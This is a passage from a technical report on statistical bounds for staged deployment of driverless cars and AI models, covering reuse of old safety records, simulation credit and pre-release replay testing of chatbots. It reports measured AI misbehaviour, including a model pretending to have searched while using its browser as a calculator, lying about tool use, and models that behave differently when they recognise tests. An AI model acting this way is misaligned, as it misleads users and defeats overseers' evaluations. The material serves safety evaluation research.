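Smaller steps also do harm if they delay a system that is safer than what it replaces. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, compared allowing driverless cars onto the market when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Waiting did not save lives in the long term under any of the conditions they explored, and under some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

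RAND illustrates this with two of the study's 500 scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, improve with use until they are 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and they save 580,000. The early cars win mainly because they start replacing human drivers 20 years sooner. Waiting came close to matching them only if the cars could improve quickly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves considered implausible. (Kalra's husband was president of a driverless-vehicle company at the time; RAND states that this had no influence on the report.)

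The study assumes that regulators know how safe the cars are when they go on sale. Koopman and Wagner point this out, and RAND concedes that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. The assumption matters a great deal in the early years. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, so 1% of the driving would account for about 370 deaths a year. Cars 10% safer would prevent 37 of these, while cars twice as dangerous would cause another 370. If the chance of the worse outcome were more than about 9%, a year of deployment on that scale would be expected to increase deaths. But a regulator would probably notice within weeks that there were two deaths a day instead of one, and could stop the deployment long before the year was over.

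Kalra also warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than any delay would. Being safer on average may not prevent such a backlash. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines that driverless cars cut annual road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but that all 10,000 victims are children hit on school crossings by cars running red lights. Few people would accept that. Koopman concludes that the cars should meet several separate limits, including one on shifting risk to vulnerable people. A team could apply the 3N/m bound to each limit.

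*The Enemy of Good* makes a strong case against demanding near-perfection, but it offers much less guidance on how large each step should be. This is because it compares launch dates up to 20 years apart, whereas the two-step production plan above slows growth for only one year.

The risk of expanding sooner depends on how good the existing record is. Waymo estimates that at least 841 people avoided injury over its 270 million driverless miles, or about three per million miles. If it doubled its service by driving four million more miles each week, it would add 208 million miles in a year. If those miles replaced human driving and the estimate held, delaying the expansion by a year would mean about 650 more people injured. The added miles could also lead to up to 2.3 events (3 × 208/270) of any given kind that Waymo's cars have never had. For a company that had driven only three million miles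 without such an event, the same expansion could lead to up to 208.

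## Does experience still count after an update or a move?

The limit of 2.3 events for a doubled Waymo service depends on counting all 270 million driverless miles as experience with the cars that will drive the next 208 million. But Waymo drove those miles with many software versions, mostly on city streets. A clean record applies to one version in one setting, and companies keep changing both. They fix faults between stages, and most expansions add new places or users.

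After a change, a team can count all of its old exposure, none of it, or part of it. Counting all of it assumes that the change did not raise the event rate. Suppose a service has handled ten million requests without a failure, and an updated version then handles 1,000 more, also without a failure. Pooling the two records gives an upper bound of about one failure in 3.3 million requests. But if the update introduced a fault that affects one request in 2,000, the chance of seeing no failure in those 1,000 would still be 61%. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) warns that uncertainty about a change often outweighs the information in the old record, so simple pooling makes an estimate look more precise than it is.

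Discarding the old record assumes that it provides no evidence about the new system. The standard IEC 61508 does this by requiring proven-in-use evidence to come from an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, consider this too strict, because small changes can make a system much less reliable but rarely do. When the harm is rare, starting again also leaves too little data for a tight bound on its rate. If Waymo released an update every month and started again each time, each version would cover about 17 million miles. Even with no deaths, the upper bound on a version's death rate would be about 16 times the human rate.

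Restarting the test after a change is practical when the reliability requirement is modest. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives a hypothetical requirement that fewer than 2.5% of a customer-support chatbot's billing conversations end in a serious failure. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 120 conversations with no serious failures, so a company could repeat the test after every change.

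Giving experience with an old system partial credit toward a new one requires a stated belief about how the two compare. Standards often accept old evidence without specifying how much weight it should carry. *A Contribution to Probabilistic Dependability Assessment* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, 2024) identifies this as a source of over-optimistic claims.

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that applying an old system's estimated reliability to its replacement can be optimistic, even when the replacement is certain to be at least as good. Suppose the old version is equally likely to have a failure rate of one in 10 uses or one in 1,000. An update improves the bad case to one in 50 and leaves the good case unchanged. After 50 clean uses of the new version, an assessor who started from the old estimate would put the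 chance of failure on the next use at one in 650, but the correct figure is one in 160. The update raised the bad case's chance of getting through 50 uses without failure from 0.5% to 36%, so the clean uses are weaker evidence against the bad case.

### How much credit can an old record earn?

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate the credit for a driverless car that stays in the same city while the season changes from winter to summer. The unit of exposure is a scenario, meaning a short sequence of events on the road, and the aim is to show that the car fails in no more than one summer scenario in 1,000. The assessor starts with three beliefs:

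- 80% confidence that the failure rate in winter is at most one in 10,000
- 80% confidence that the failure rate in summer is at most one in 10,000
- 90% confidence that the summer rate is no higher than the winter rate

The 90% is based on an estimate that difficult scenarios, such as rain or poor visibility, make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. The paper does not show how 90% follows from that difference.

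The method then uses the worst prior that fits these beliefs. After 200 clean summer scenarios, confidence that the car meets the limit is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%. The paper concludes that 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, so each old scenario is worth roughly an eighth of a new one. Further winter driving raises confidence by less and less.

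The reason is easier to see with the kind of prior that Salako and colleagues identified as the worst for such beliefs. The last column gives the chance of completing 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios without a failure.

| Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate | Prior probability | Chance of a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 70% | 89% |
| Zero | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 82% |
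| Just over 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 30% |
| Always fails | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 0% |

A low failure rate in winter is good evidence against the possibility that a car fails too often in both seasons. But the car could still be perfect in winter and fail too often in summer, which limits how much winter driving can count toward showing that it is reliable in summer.

This prior satisfies all three beliefs and gives a confidence of 0.7 × 0.887 / (0.7 × 0.887 + 0.1 × 0.819 + 0.1 × 0.301), or 84.7%, so the published 89.9% appears too high for a worst case. By the same method, 200 summer scenarios alone give 82.7%, and reaching 84.7% without any winter driving would take about 360. The winter record is therefore worth about 160 summer scenarios instead of 120, still a small fraction of 1,000.

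A very long record in the old setting can even increase the mileage needed in the new one. In an example from Salako and colleagues, a company moves its cars from one city to another and wants 95% confidence that they cause no more than one death per 100 million miles there. It is 90% confident that they achieve one per 10 billion miles in each city, and 95% confident that the second city is no worse than the first. With no record from the first city, it needs 75.5 million fatality-free miles in the second. By the paper's formula, 460 million fatality-free miles in the first city reduce this to about 17 million, but 10 billion raise it to about 112 million.

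This happens because a car that only just meets the goal would have a 37% chance of driving ten billion miles without a death. The long record therefore makes it more likely that the car is almost perfect in the first city, and under the stated beliefs such a car could be dangerous in the second. Few engineers would accept that conclusion. Salako and colleagues treat results like this as a reason to check whether the stated beliefs match the evidence.

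### When is "no worse" a reasonable belief?

Salako and colleagues give several possible reasons to believe that an update or a move has not made a system less safe. Engineers may have removed known faults, added an independent safety monitor, or collected the old record in harder conditions than the new ones. None of these reasons is certain, since repairs sometimes introduce faults, so the team should base its confidence on how often similar changes have made things worse.

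Staged deployment usually goes the other way, from easier conditions to harder ones. Waymo could not have assumed that freeways were no worse than city streets, so this method would have given its city miles little weight as evidence about freeways. A team can still reuse part of such a record if it keeps separate counts for different conditions, as *CUBICS* does for combinations such as rain at night. Suppose a pilot completes 10,000 scenarios without a failure, 500 of them in rain. The pooled upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000, but the bound for rain is 3 in 500. In a city where 40% of driving is in rain, the overall failure rate could be as high as 0.4 × 3/500, or 24 in 10,000, even if the car never failed in dry weather.

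Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues study the same car in a new setting and leave software updates to future work. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024) covered updates earlier, in *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*. They found that the old version's record helps most in predicting the new version's reliability while there is still little experience with it.

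Littlewood and colleagues show how to combine a short new test with an old record. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the old version fails at most once in 1,000 uses and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any test, the worst-case chance that the new version fails on its next use is 11%, because it could fail every time if either belief is wrong. Ten uses without a failure reduce that chance to 0.5%, and 1,000 reduce it to just over 0.1%. Further uses without a failure cannot bring it below 0.1% unless the assessor also gives the old version some chance of being free of faults. A short test after an update therefore helps catch gross faults, but it cannot make up for weak knowledge of the old version.

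### Old logs with missing details

The value of an old record also depends on what the team wrote down. Salako and Muhammad study logs that record each failure without its type. They consider a safety monitor that can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. The assessor is 90% confident that the monitor makes at most one mistake in about nine billion decisions, and assumes that each type of mistake happens at least once in a million billion decisions.

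Suppose the monitor makes about 900 billion decisions without a mistake and then makes one. The worst-case analysis then requires more decisions without a mistake to restore 95% confidence in the failure limit that the earlier record supported. It requires about 10 billion if the log does not give the type of mistake, and about 10 trillion if it does.

A more detailed log makes the assessor more demanding because it shows what type of mistake occurred. For example, the log may show that the monitor missed a danger. A monitor that meets its target might make nearly all its rare mistakes by intervening needlessly, and so almost never miss a danger. If so, a missed danger is strong evidence that the monitor does not meet the target. An analysis based only on the fact that a failure occurred cannot take this into account. It uses the worst prior for the total failure rate, but that prior is not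 the worst once the type is known.

The effect is even stronger without the assumed minimum for each type. One mistake of a known type then reduces the worst-case confidence to zero, and no amount of failure-free operation restores it. If there have been no failures, the missing detail makes no difference.

When logs are incomplete, Salako and Muhammad suggest repeating the calculation for every possible combination of failure types and using the lowest confidence. Failure types also matter for updates. If engineers make a monitor quicker to intervene, it will probably miss fewer dangers but intervene needlessly more often, and they cannot tell from a log of total failures whether that change would have helped. The results apply only between significant updates, so each log entry should also record the software version.

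### Can a falling failure rate vouch for the next version?

*Reliability growth models* are designed for systems that keep changing. They assume that each failure reveals a fault, which engineers then try to fix, so the gaps between failures tend to grow. The models fit a curve to the past gaps and use it to predict the next gap.

Zhao and colleagues applied eight of these models to 51 months of Waymo's road tests. In that time there were 528 *disengagements*, in which control passed from the automated system to the safety driver. After each one, the models predicted the median distance to the next. Their predictions differed widely, and most of the models proved consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. The researchers then used each model's past errors to correct its later predictions, which brought most of them into rough agreement. By the end of the data, the best estimate was 7,000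 to 8,000 miles. (Waymo reported only monthly totals, so the researchers had to place the disengagements at random within each month.)

Such forecasts can help a company plan its tests, but the latest update could still break the trend, and the team might not notice for some time. If an update doubled the disengagement rate, the median distance to the first disengagement would fall from about 7,500 miles to 3,750, but a first disengagement at 3,750 miles would not have looked unusual before the update either. If the rate doubled for an event that used to happen once in 100 million miles, the team would still have a 50% chance of seeing no such event in the first 35 million miles.

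A team can also treat each update as one exposure. If it has released 50 updates and none has made the system seriously worse, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 6% on the share of bad updates. At one update a week, that could still mean about three bad updates a year.

### When is an AI model a new system?

An AI service can change even if the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same. For Zhao, the tested version includes the system prompt, the documents the service retrieves, its filters and how it routes requests. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds memory, tool-use rules and workflows, and recommends testing the complete configuration that will go into service.

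The size of an edit doesn't reliably predict its effect. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing the format of prompts, but not their meaning, altered the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that further training on a narrow task may change which requests a model refuses outside that task. A new tool can also make a new kind of harm possible. If a company lets an email assistant send messages instead of only drafting them, the old record includes no cases in which the assistant could have sent a message wrongly, however many drafts it covers.

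New users can matter as much as a new model, because they may ask different questions. Zhao reports that GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a service's questions resembled the first set and 10% resembled the second, it would answer about 87% correctly. With those proportions reversed, it would answer about 59% correctly.

An update can introduce new failures even when it clearly improves a model overall. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compares versions of models that judge whether search results are relevant. With one prompt, Llama 3.1 got wrong 6.7% of the cases that Llama 3 had got right. Llama 3 got wrong 21.8% of the cases that Llama 3.1 got right, which implies that the newer model was right about 19% more often overall. Comparing only the totals would miss the new errors, which matters if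 one of them could cause severe harm.

A team can measure how much has changed by giving both versions the same requests. *RADE* (2026) proposes counting the share for which the type of outcome differs, for example because one version answers and the other refuses. If every failure showed up in the recorded outcome, the new version's failure rate could not exceed the old rate plus this share. Suppose the old version handled 300,000 requests without a failure, which bounds its failure rate at one in 100,000 with 95% confidence. If the two versions then produce the same type of outcome on all 3,000 requests in a comparison, the share that changed could still be one in 1,000, also at 95% confidence. The bound for the new version is therefore about one in 990, with at least 90% confidence. To keep most of the old record's value, the comparison has to be about as large as that record.

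That may be practical, because a computer can compare outcomes without anyone marking the answers. But *RADE* acknowledges that the measure misses changes in an answer's content when its type stays the same. If a chatbot gives correct medical advice before an update and dangerous advice afterwards, both responses count as "answered".

AI developers' published rules for repeating a safety assessment mostly concern larger changes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy of reassessing later versions of a model if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. *Silent Revision* (2026) describes a framework that tied reassessment to a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of the scale of training, and later replaced this with a report every three to six months. These rules make sense for tracking dangerous capabilities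 but are too coarse for deciding whether old exposure still counts, since a new system prompt or a weaker filter can suddenly change the rate of harmful answers without making the model more capable.

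## How much do simulated miles and replayed conversations count?

A newly changed system has little or no real-world exposure of its own. Before release, a team can test a driving system in simulated traffic or have a chatbot respond to conversations that users had with the previous model. The team can build up this exposure quickly by running many computers at once, without anyone getting hurt. It can also include dangerous situations that a real car might take years to encounter.

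### Making rare events common

A simulator full of dangerous situations produces far more crashes than real traffic does. *Importance sampling* corrects for this. The team draws its test runs from a distribution q in which danger is common, then weights each run to restore its real frequency. If P(x) is the probability of situation x in real use and q(x) is its probability in the test, then

event rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ I(x) × P(x)/q(x)

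The sum covers all n runs, and I(x) is 1 if the run ended in an event and 0 if it did not.

Suppose another driver cuts in sharply on one robotaxi trip in 100,000, and the robotaxi crashes in one in ten of these cases. The crash rate is then one per million trips. Measuring it with a standard error of about 10% takes 100 crashes, or 100 million ordinary trips. If the team simulates only sharp cut-ins and weights each run by 1/100,000, 1,000 runs give about 100 crashes and the same precision. If none of the 1,000 runs ends in a crash, the upper bound is 3/1,000 per cut-in, or 3 per 100 million trips, the same as after 100 million ordinary trips without a crash.

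This calculation needs a real-world figure for how often cut-ins happen. If they actually happen on one trip in 10,000, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate. The test distribution also has to include every situation in which a crash is possible. If the cars also crash once per million trips without any cut-in, the true rate is double the estimate, and simulating more cut-ins won't reveal the error.

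The team could make half of its 1,000 runs ordinary trips, but each would have a weight of about 2. A single crash among them would add 2/1,000 to the estimate, or 2,000 times the crash rate from cut-ins. The estimate would therefore usually be too low and occasionally far too high. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* says that such variance can make importance sampling severely inefficient in complex traffic.

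### Two thousand times fewer tests

Early work avoided this problem by studying one kind of crash at a time. In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) simulated unsafe cut-ins and calculated that 1,000 test miles contained as many challenges as 2 to 20 million miles of real driving.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues extended the method to streams of traffic. They simulated ordinary traffic using recordings of human drivers, then trained a neural network to decide when a car near the autonomous vehicle should do something dangerous. The other cars continued to drive normally.

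In the basic experiment, the car under test drove 400 metres along a two-lane highway. It crashed about 1.6 times per 10 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic and 3.2 times per 1,000 in the dangerous version. In ordinary traffic, measuring the crash rate to within 30% at 90% confidence takes (1.645/0.3)², or about 30, crashes, which required 190 million tests. The dangerous version required 91,000 tests, about 2,100 times fewer. Those tests would include about 290 crashes. More crashes are needed in the dangerous version because crashes with very unequal weights carry less information than the same number with equal weights.

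To validate the method, Feng and colleagues ran 234 million ordinary tests and 3.15 million dangerous ones. After weighting, the two sets gave matching results for the rates of different crash types, crash severity and near misses, within the precision of the tests. They also drove a real car on two test tracks while its software received simulated traffic. They needed 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, instead of more than 20 million on each.

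The dangerous simulation gives the same answers as the ordinary one, so the weights work, but this does not show that either simulation matches real crash records. The simulations varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, but not the weather or temporary changes to the road. A car could do well in them and still drive into a freeway construction zone, as Waymo's cars did.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent assessors use this kind of test before a large deployment, without needing access to the car's software. It also proposes a set of fixed scenarios, similar to a human driving test, because cars that rely on machine learning can also fail in routine traffic. It cites a study in which more than 90% of driverless-car crashes involved no unusual road conditions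 or dangerous behaviour beforehand. The tests assume that the car's equipment is working, so they would not cover a failure like the wheel that came off a Waymo car.

### The part that only real exposure can bound

The limit on what simulation can show follows from splitting the real event rate in two:

λ = λ_S + λ_U

Here λ_S is the rate of events the simulator can produce, and λ_U is the rate of events it cannot. After n simulated units with no event, the simulator's own rate is at most 3/n. The real rate of the same events could be higher by some error b. If m units of real exposure have included no event of the second kind, λ_U is at most 3/m. Therefore

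λ ≤ (3/n + b) + 3/m

Each bound holds with 95% confidence, so the sum holds with at least 90%, provided the team has not underestimated b.

Suppose a company's cars have crashed 20 times in 10 million real miles, always in ways its simulator can reproduce. The upper bound on their crash rate is 2.9 per million miles. Engineers fix the fault, and the new version completes a billion simulated miles without a crash. If b is 0.1 per million miles, the new version's upper bound is 0.003 + 0.1 + 0.3, or about 0.4 per million miles, as long as the fix has not added faults that the simulator misses. Simulation has cut the upper bound to about one-seventh. Another 99 billion simulated miles would lower it by less than 0.003, so lowering it much further requires a better simulator or more real driving.

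If the ten million real miles had passed without a crash, they alone would have limited the total rate to 0.3 per million, and simulation would not have lowered that bound. Koopman and Wagner's imaginary developer is in a similar position, because its simulated miles cannot include the rare events missing from its road data.

A team can try to show that λ_U is a small share of the total. If the simulator reproduces all 60 crashes in the company's files, and engineers did not use those crashes to build it, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 5% on the share of crashes it cannot reproduce. This bound applies only to crashes like the recorded ones. It provides little evidence about rarer, more severe crashes or about roads the cars have not yet used.

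### Checking the simulator

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies testing cars on chosen scenarios cannot yet say when to stop, how much risk remains, or how simulator errors affect the result. They also cannot assume that chosen scenarios improve safety more than ordinary driving does. Suppose a team runs ten tests on each of 100 kinds of scenario, one of which contains a fault. If that kind makes up 0.1% of real driving, 1,000 random scenarios would include it only about once, so choosing scenarios is more likely to reveal the fault. If it makes up 20%, random testing would include it about 200 times and be more likely to reveal the fault.

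Finding many faults may also improve safety only slightly. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of IBM software in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use.

They suggest checking a simulator by comparing its failure rate with the rate in a limited set of real tests. The two rates can differ because of random error in the simulated sample, random error in the real sample, and the simulator's bias. More simulated runs reduce only the random error in the simulated sample.

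In a worked example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The team wants 95% confidence that the two rates are within two percentage points of each other, but has only 83%. Doubling the simulated runs raises this to 91%. The team then improves the simulator, which now gives 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%), just enough to reach 95% confidence. A further 50,000 runs put the simulated rate between 2.7% and 3.0%.

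That narrow range is for the simulator's rate. If the real rate can differ from the simulator's by two percentage points, it could be anywhere from 0.7% to 5.0%. The original 500 road scenarios alone give a 95% interval of 1.8% to 5.0%, so a simulator that passes this test adds nothing to what the road sample showed about the overall rate. Zhao and colleagues offer the example only as an illustration and leave a proper method for combining road and simulator data to later work.

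Rare failures make a simulator even harder to validate. If a car fails in one real scenario in 10,000, a sample of 500 road scenarios has a 95% chance of including no failure. A simulator that cannot produce the failure will then match the road data perfectly. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues also want evidence about the simulator's physical models and how engineers developed it. They point out that missing a real hazard is much worse than producing a false one, so a test should weigh the two errors differently.

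Regulators have begun to ask for such evidence. In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully driverless systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* reports that manufacturers must use credible test methods, such as simulation, track tests and real-world trials. The proposal behind the rules also called for a safety case and monitoring after deployment (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). An amendment also proposed in June 2026 would require manufacturers to document what each simulation tool covers and its limitations, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An earlier UN regulation on driver assistance has an annex on assessing the credibility of virtual tests.

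An assessor can use a list of limitations to identify which events belong in λ_U, but not to estimate how often they happen. The car safety standard ISO 21448 has a similar requirement for road tests, using the calculation behind the rule of three to set the distance to drive without a hazardous event. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) stresses that this calculation is valid only if the tests sufficiently cover both known and unknown hazardous scenarios.

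### Replaying conversations with a new model

An AI developer can test a new model on real situations instead of invented ones. In OpenAI's method, Deployment Simulation, the team picks random points in recent conversations with an older model, removes the reply that came next, and has the new model write its own. Another AI model then checks each new reply for known kinds of misbehaviour. The team uses the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release, when it can repeat the measurement on real traffic.

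In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use. They registered their first forecasts before the release, then improved the method and revised the forecasts after the release but before looking at the real rates.

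Replayed conversations also make it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave differently. A separate copy of GPT-5.2, asked whether each conversation was real or a test, labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% for conventional test sets.

The forecasts were best at predicting the direction of large changes. Over three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in 7. Across all kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, replays correctly predicted the direction of 84% of such changes. For smaller changes in disallowed content, replays were right in only 8 of 14 cases and the difficult prompts in 9.

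OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the typical forecast error as a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. The table shows how often the GPT-5.4 forecasts were closer to the real rate than those from two simpler methods.

| Compared with | Categories | Replay forecast was closer |
|---|---|---|
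| Previous model's real rate | All | 11 of 20 |
| Previous model's real rate | Rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | 8 of 11 |
| Previous model's real rate | Rate changed by less | 3 of 9 |
| Forecast from difficult prompts | Disallowed content, where available | 6 of 9 |

Overall, the replays were no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change. Williams and colleagues' planned test of this, which scored each forecast by how probable it made the real counts, gave a p-value of 0.66. The original forecasts, made before release, did no better. Many rates barely changed between the two models, so the old rate was already a good forecast. The replays did help with large changes, which matter most for a safety gate, but the team cannot know in advance which rates will change.

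### A 21-fold miss

The largest error for GPT-5.4 involved *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. The previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been off by a factor of only about three. If OpenAI had set a limit of 10 per 100,000, the model would have passed based on the forecast, even though its real rate was more than three times the limit.

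Such errors could have arisen either because users asked GPT-5.4 different questions from those in the old conversations or because the replay ran the model under different conditions from the live service. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. This removed the difference in questions, so any remaining gap had to come from the replay conditions.

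Those conditions caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the live service, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replays and the software behind the live service. They have since corrected it. More replays would not have reduced the error, because it was part of b.

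Tools such as web search are harder to copy because their results keep changing. Letting an unreleased model use live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. For about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI staff, the researchers had another AI model imitate the tools. They gave it the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. A judge model saw a real and a simulated version of each task and had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is encouraging, but a simulation that looks realistic can still get the rate of a rare behaviour wrong.

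The main study left out business customers, conversations with attached files and software that connects to the model directly. It replayed only one reply at a time, so it could not show how users would respond to the new model over a longer conversation. Preliminary tests with more turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts. Driving logs have a similar weakness, and Salako and Muhammad caution that reconstructions based on them depend on the model used to produce them.

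OpenAI does not expect its replays to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A million replays have a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to look for such failures, and the next section covers ways to extrapolate to them. Neither approach would help if a new feature led users to make requests that don't appear in any old conversation.

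Outside researchers cannot see OpenAI's data, so their estimates are less accurate. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. In the main study, the average error was a factor of 2.4 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. But errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to long tasks with tools, which are largely absent from WildChat's mostly short chats.

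### When a simulated unit earns credit

A simulated mile or reply should count toward a gate only if the simulator can produce the event in question. A team can check this with known failures, like the positive controls described earlier. OpenAI's replays passed one such check, because an automated review of them would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it. The mix of simulated situations also has to match the next stage, with frequencies taken from real use.

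The team then needs a record of how wrong the simulator has been. Before each new system enters service, the team should record the simulator's forecasts, then compare them with what happens. The errors show how much stricter the simulated test has to be than a real one. For example, if the limit is 10 bad replies per 100,000, a clean simulated record has to be long enough to show a rate below that limit by a margin based on those errors.

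| Allowance for simulator error | Simulated rate to rule out | Clean simulated replies needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 per 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 1.5 times (typical error) | 6.7 per 100,000 | 45,000 |
| 2.5 times (worst error with a perfect copy of the service) | 4 per 100,000 | 75,000 |
| 21 times (worst error for GPT-5.4) | 0.48 per 100,000 | 630,000 |

In the last row, a simulated reply counts for one twenty-first of a real one. This discount is much larger than the method's typical error of 1.5 because the gate also has to allow for bad forecasts. Even if a new kind of misbehaviour resembles the 20 that OpenAI tracked, there is about a 5% chance that its forecast will be further off than the worst of theirs. OpenAI could justify a smaller discount by showing that its corrected software avoids such errors in later releases.

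This credit applies only to λ_S. For events the simulator cannot produce, the size of the next stage still depends on real exposure, through the 3N/m bound. A small real stage can also test the simulator. If OpenAI had checked 10,000 live replies from GPT-5.4 for calculator hacking, it would have had about a 1% chance of finding two or more cases at the forecast rate, but an 87% chance at the real rate.

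## What can a limited beta of an AI model show about rare severe harms?

AI developers often give a small group of people access to a model in a limited beta before its general release. Suppose 1,000 people, the size of Anthropic's first browser pilot, each make 600 requests in a month, and none of the 600,000 answers causes serious harm. By the rule of three, the rate of seriously harmful answers could still be as high as one in 200,000. At a billion requests a day, that rate would produce 5,000 such answers daily.

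Even this bound assumes that one person's requests are independent, but people tend to return to the same subjects. Kaur's correction for related test prompts also applies here. With 600 requests per user and a correlation of only 0.01, it divides the exposure by 1 + 599 × 0.01, or about 7. For a harm counted per user, such as emotional dependence, the bound is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's figure of 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025. The table applies the bounds to a service of about that size.

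| What the beta counts | Effective exposure | 95% upper bound | What the bound allows after general release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent requests | 600,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 5,000 harmful answers a day |
| Slightly correlated requests | 86,000 | 1 in 29,000 | 35,000 harmful answers a day |
| Users | 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 2.4 million people harmed |

The beta can still reveal common faults, since one that harmed 1% of users would almost certainly have appeared. But showing that the model gives no more than one harmful answer a day would take three billion requests without a harmful answer, or 600 requests from each of five million people.

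A beta with 1,000 users may include none of the people most likely to misuse the model. If one user in 10,000 tries to get dangerous information from it, there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 typical users include no such person. At that rate, a service with 800 million users would have 80,000 of them.

### People in crisis

A small beta may also miss people who are especially vulnerable. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users (about 1.2 million people) had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% (about 560,000) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In any one week, a group of 1,000 typical users would have a 22% chance of including nobody in the first category and a 50% chance of including nobody in the second.

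Even if the beta includes a few such people, the model may respond well to all of them. Suppose it responds dangerously to one in ten users who show signs of suicidal planning. That is about one in 6,700 of all users, so a beta with 1,000 users has an 86% chance of going a week without a dangerous response. With 800 million users, about 120,000 people a week would receive one.

OpenAI therefore also tests its models on conversations chosen because they are likely to go wrong. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automated grader found that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the earlier version. Such a test can show that one model is better than another with far fewer conversations than ordinary use would require, but, like the attack tests on Anthropic's browser tool, it can't show how often the model fails in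 ordinary use.

Deciding which responses count as failures is also hard. When clinicians judged the same responses to mental health conversations, they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was acceptable. A beta with one or two borderline cases could therefore pass or fail depending on who reviewed them.

### Forecasting from the riskiest requests

A beta normally records one answer to each request. But language models choose their words partly at random, so a request that gets a safe answer today may get a harmful one tomorrow. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this randomness to learn more from each request. It defines a request's *elicitation probability* as the chance that the model's answer will show a particular behaviour. If that probability is 1%, a single answer will look safe 99 times in 100, but a few hundred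 answers will usually reveal the problem.

The method measures this probability for each request in a small test and uses the ten riskiest to forecast how dangerous the riskiest request will be in a much larger set. If p(n) is the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds, the forecast assumes that

−ln p(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k come from a straight line fitted to the ten riskiest requests, after taking logarithms of both sides.

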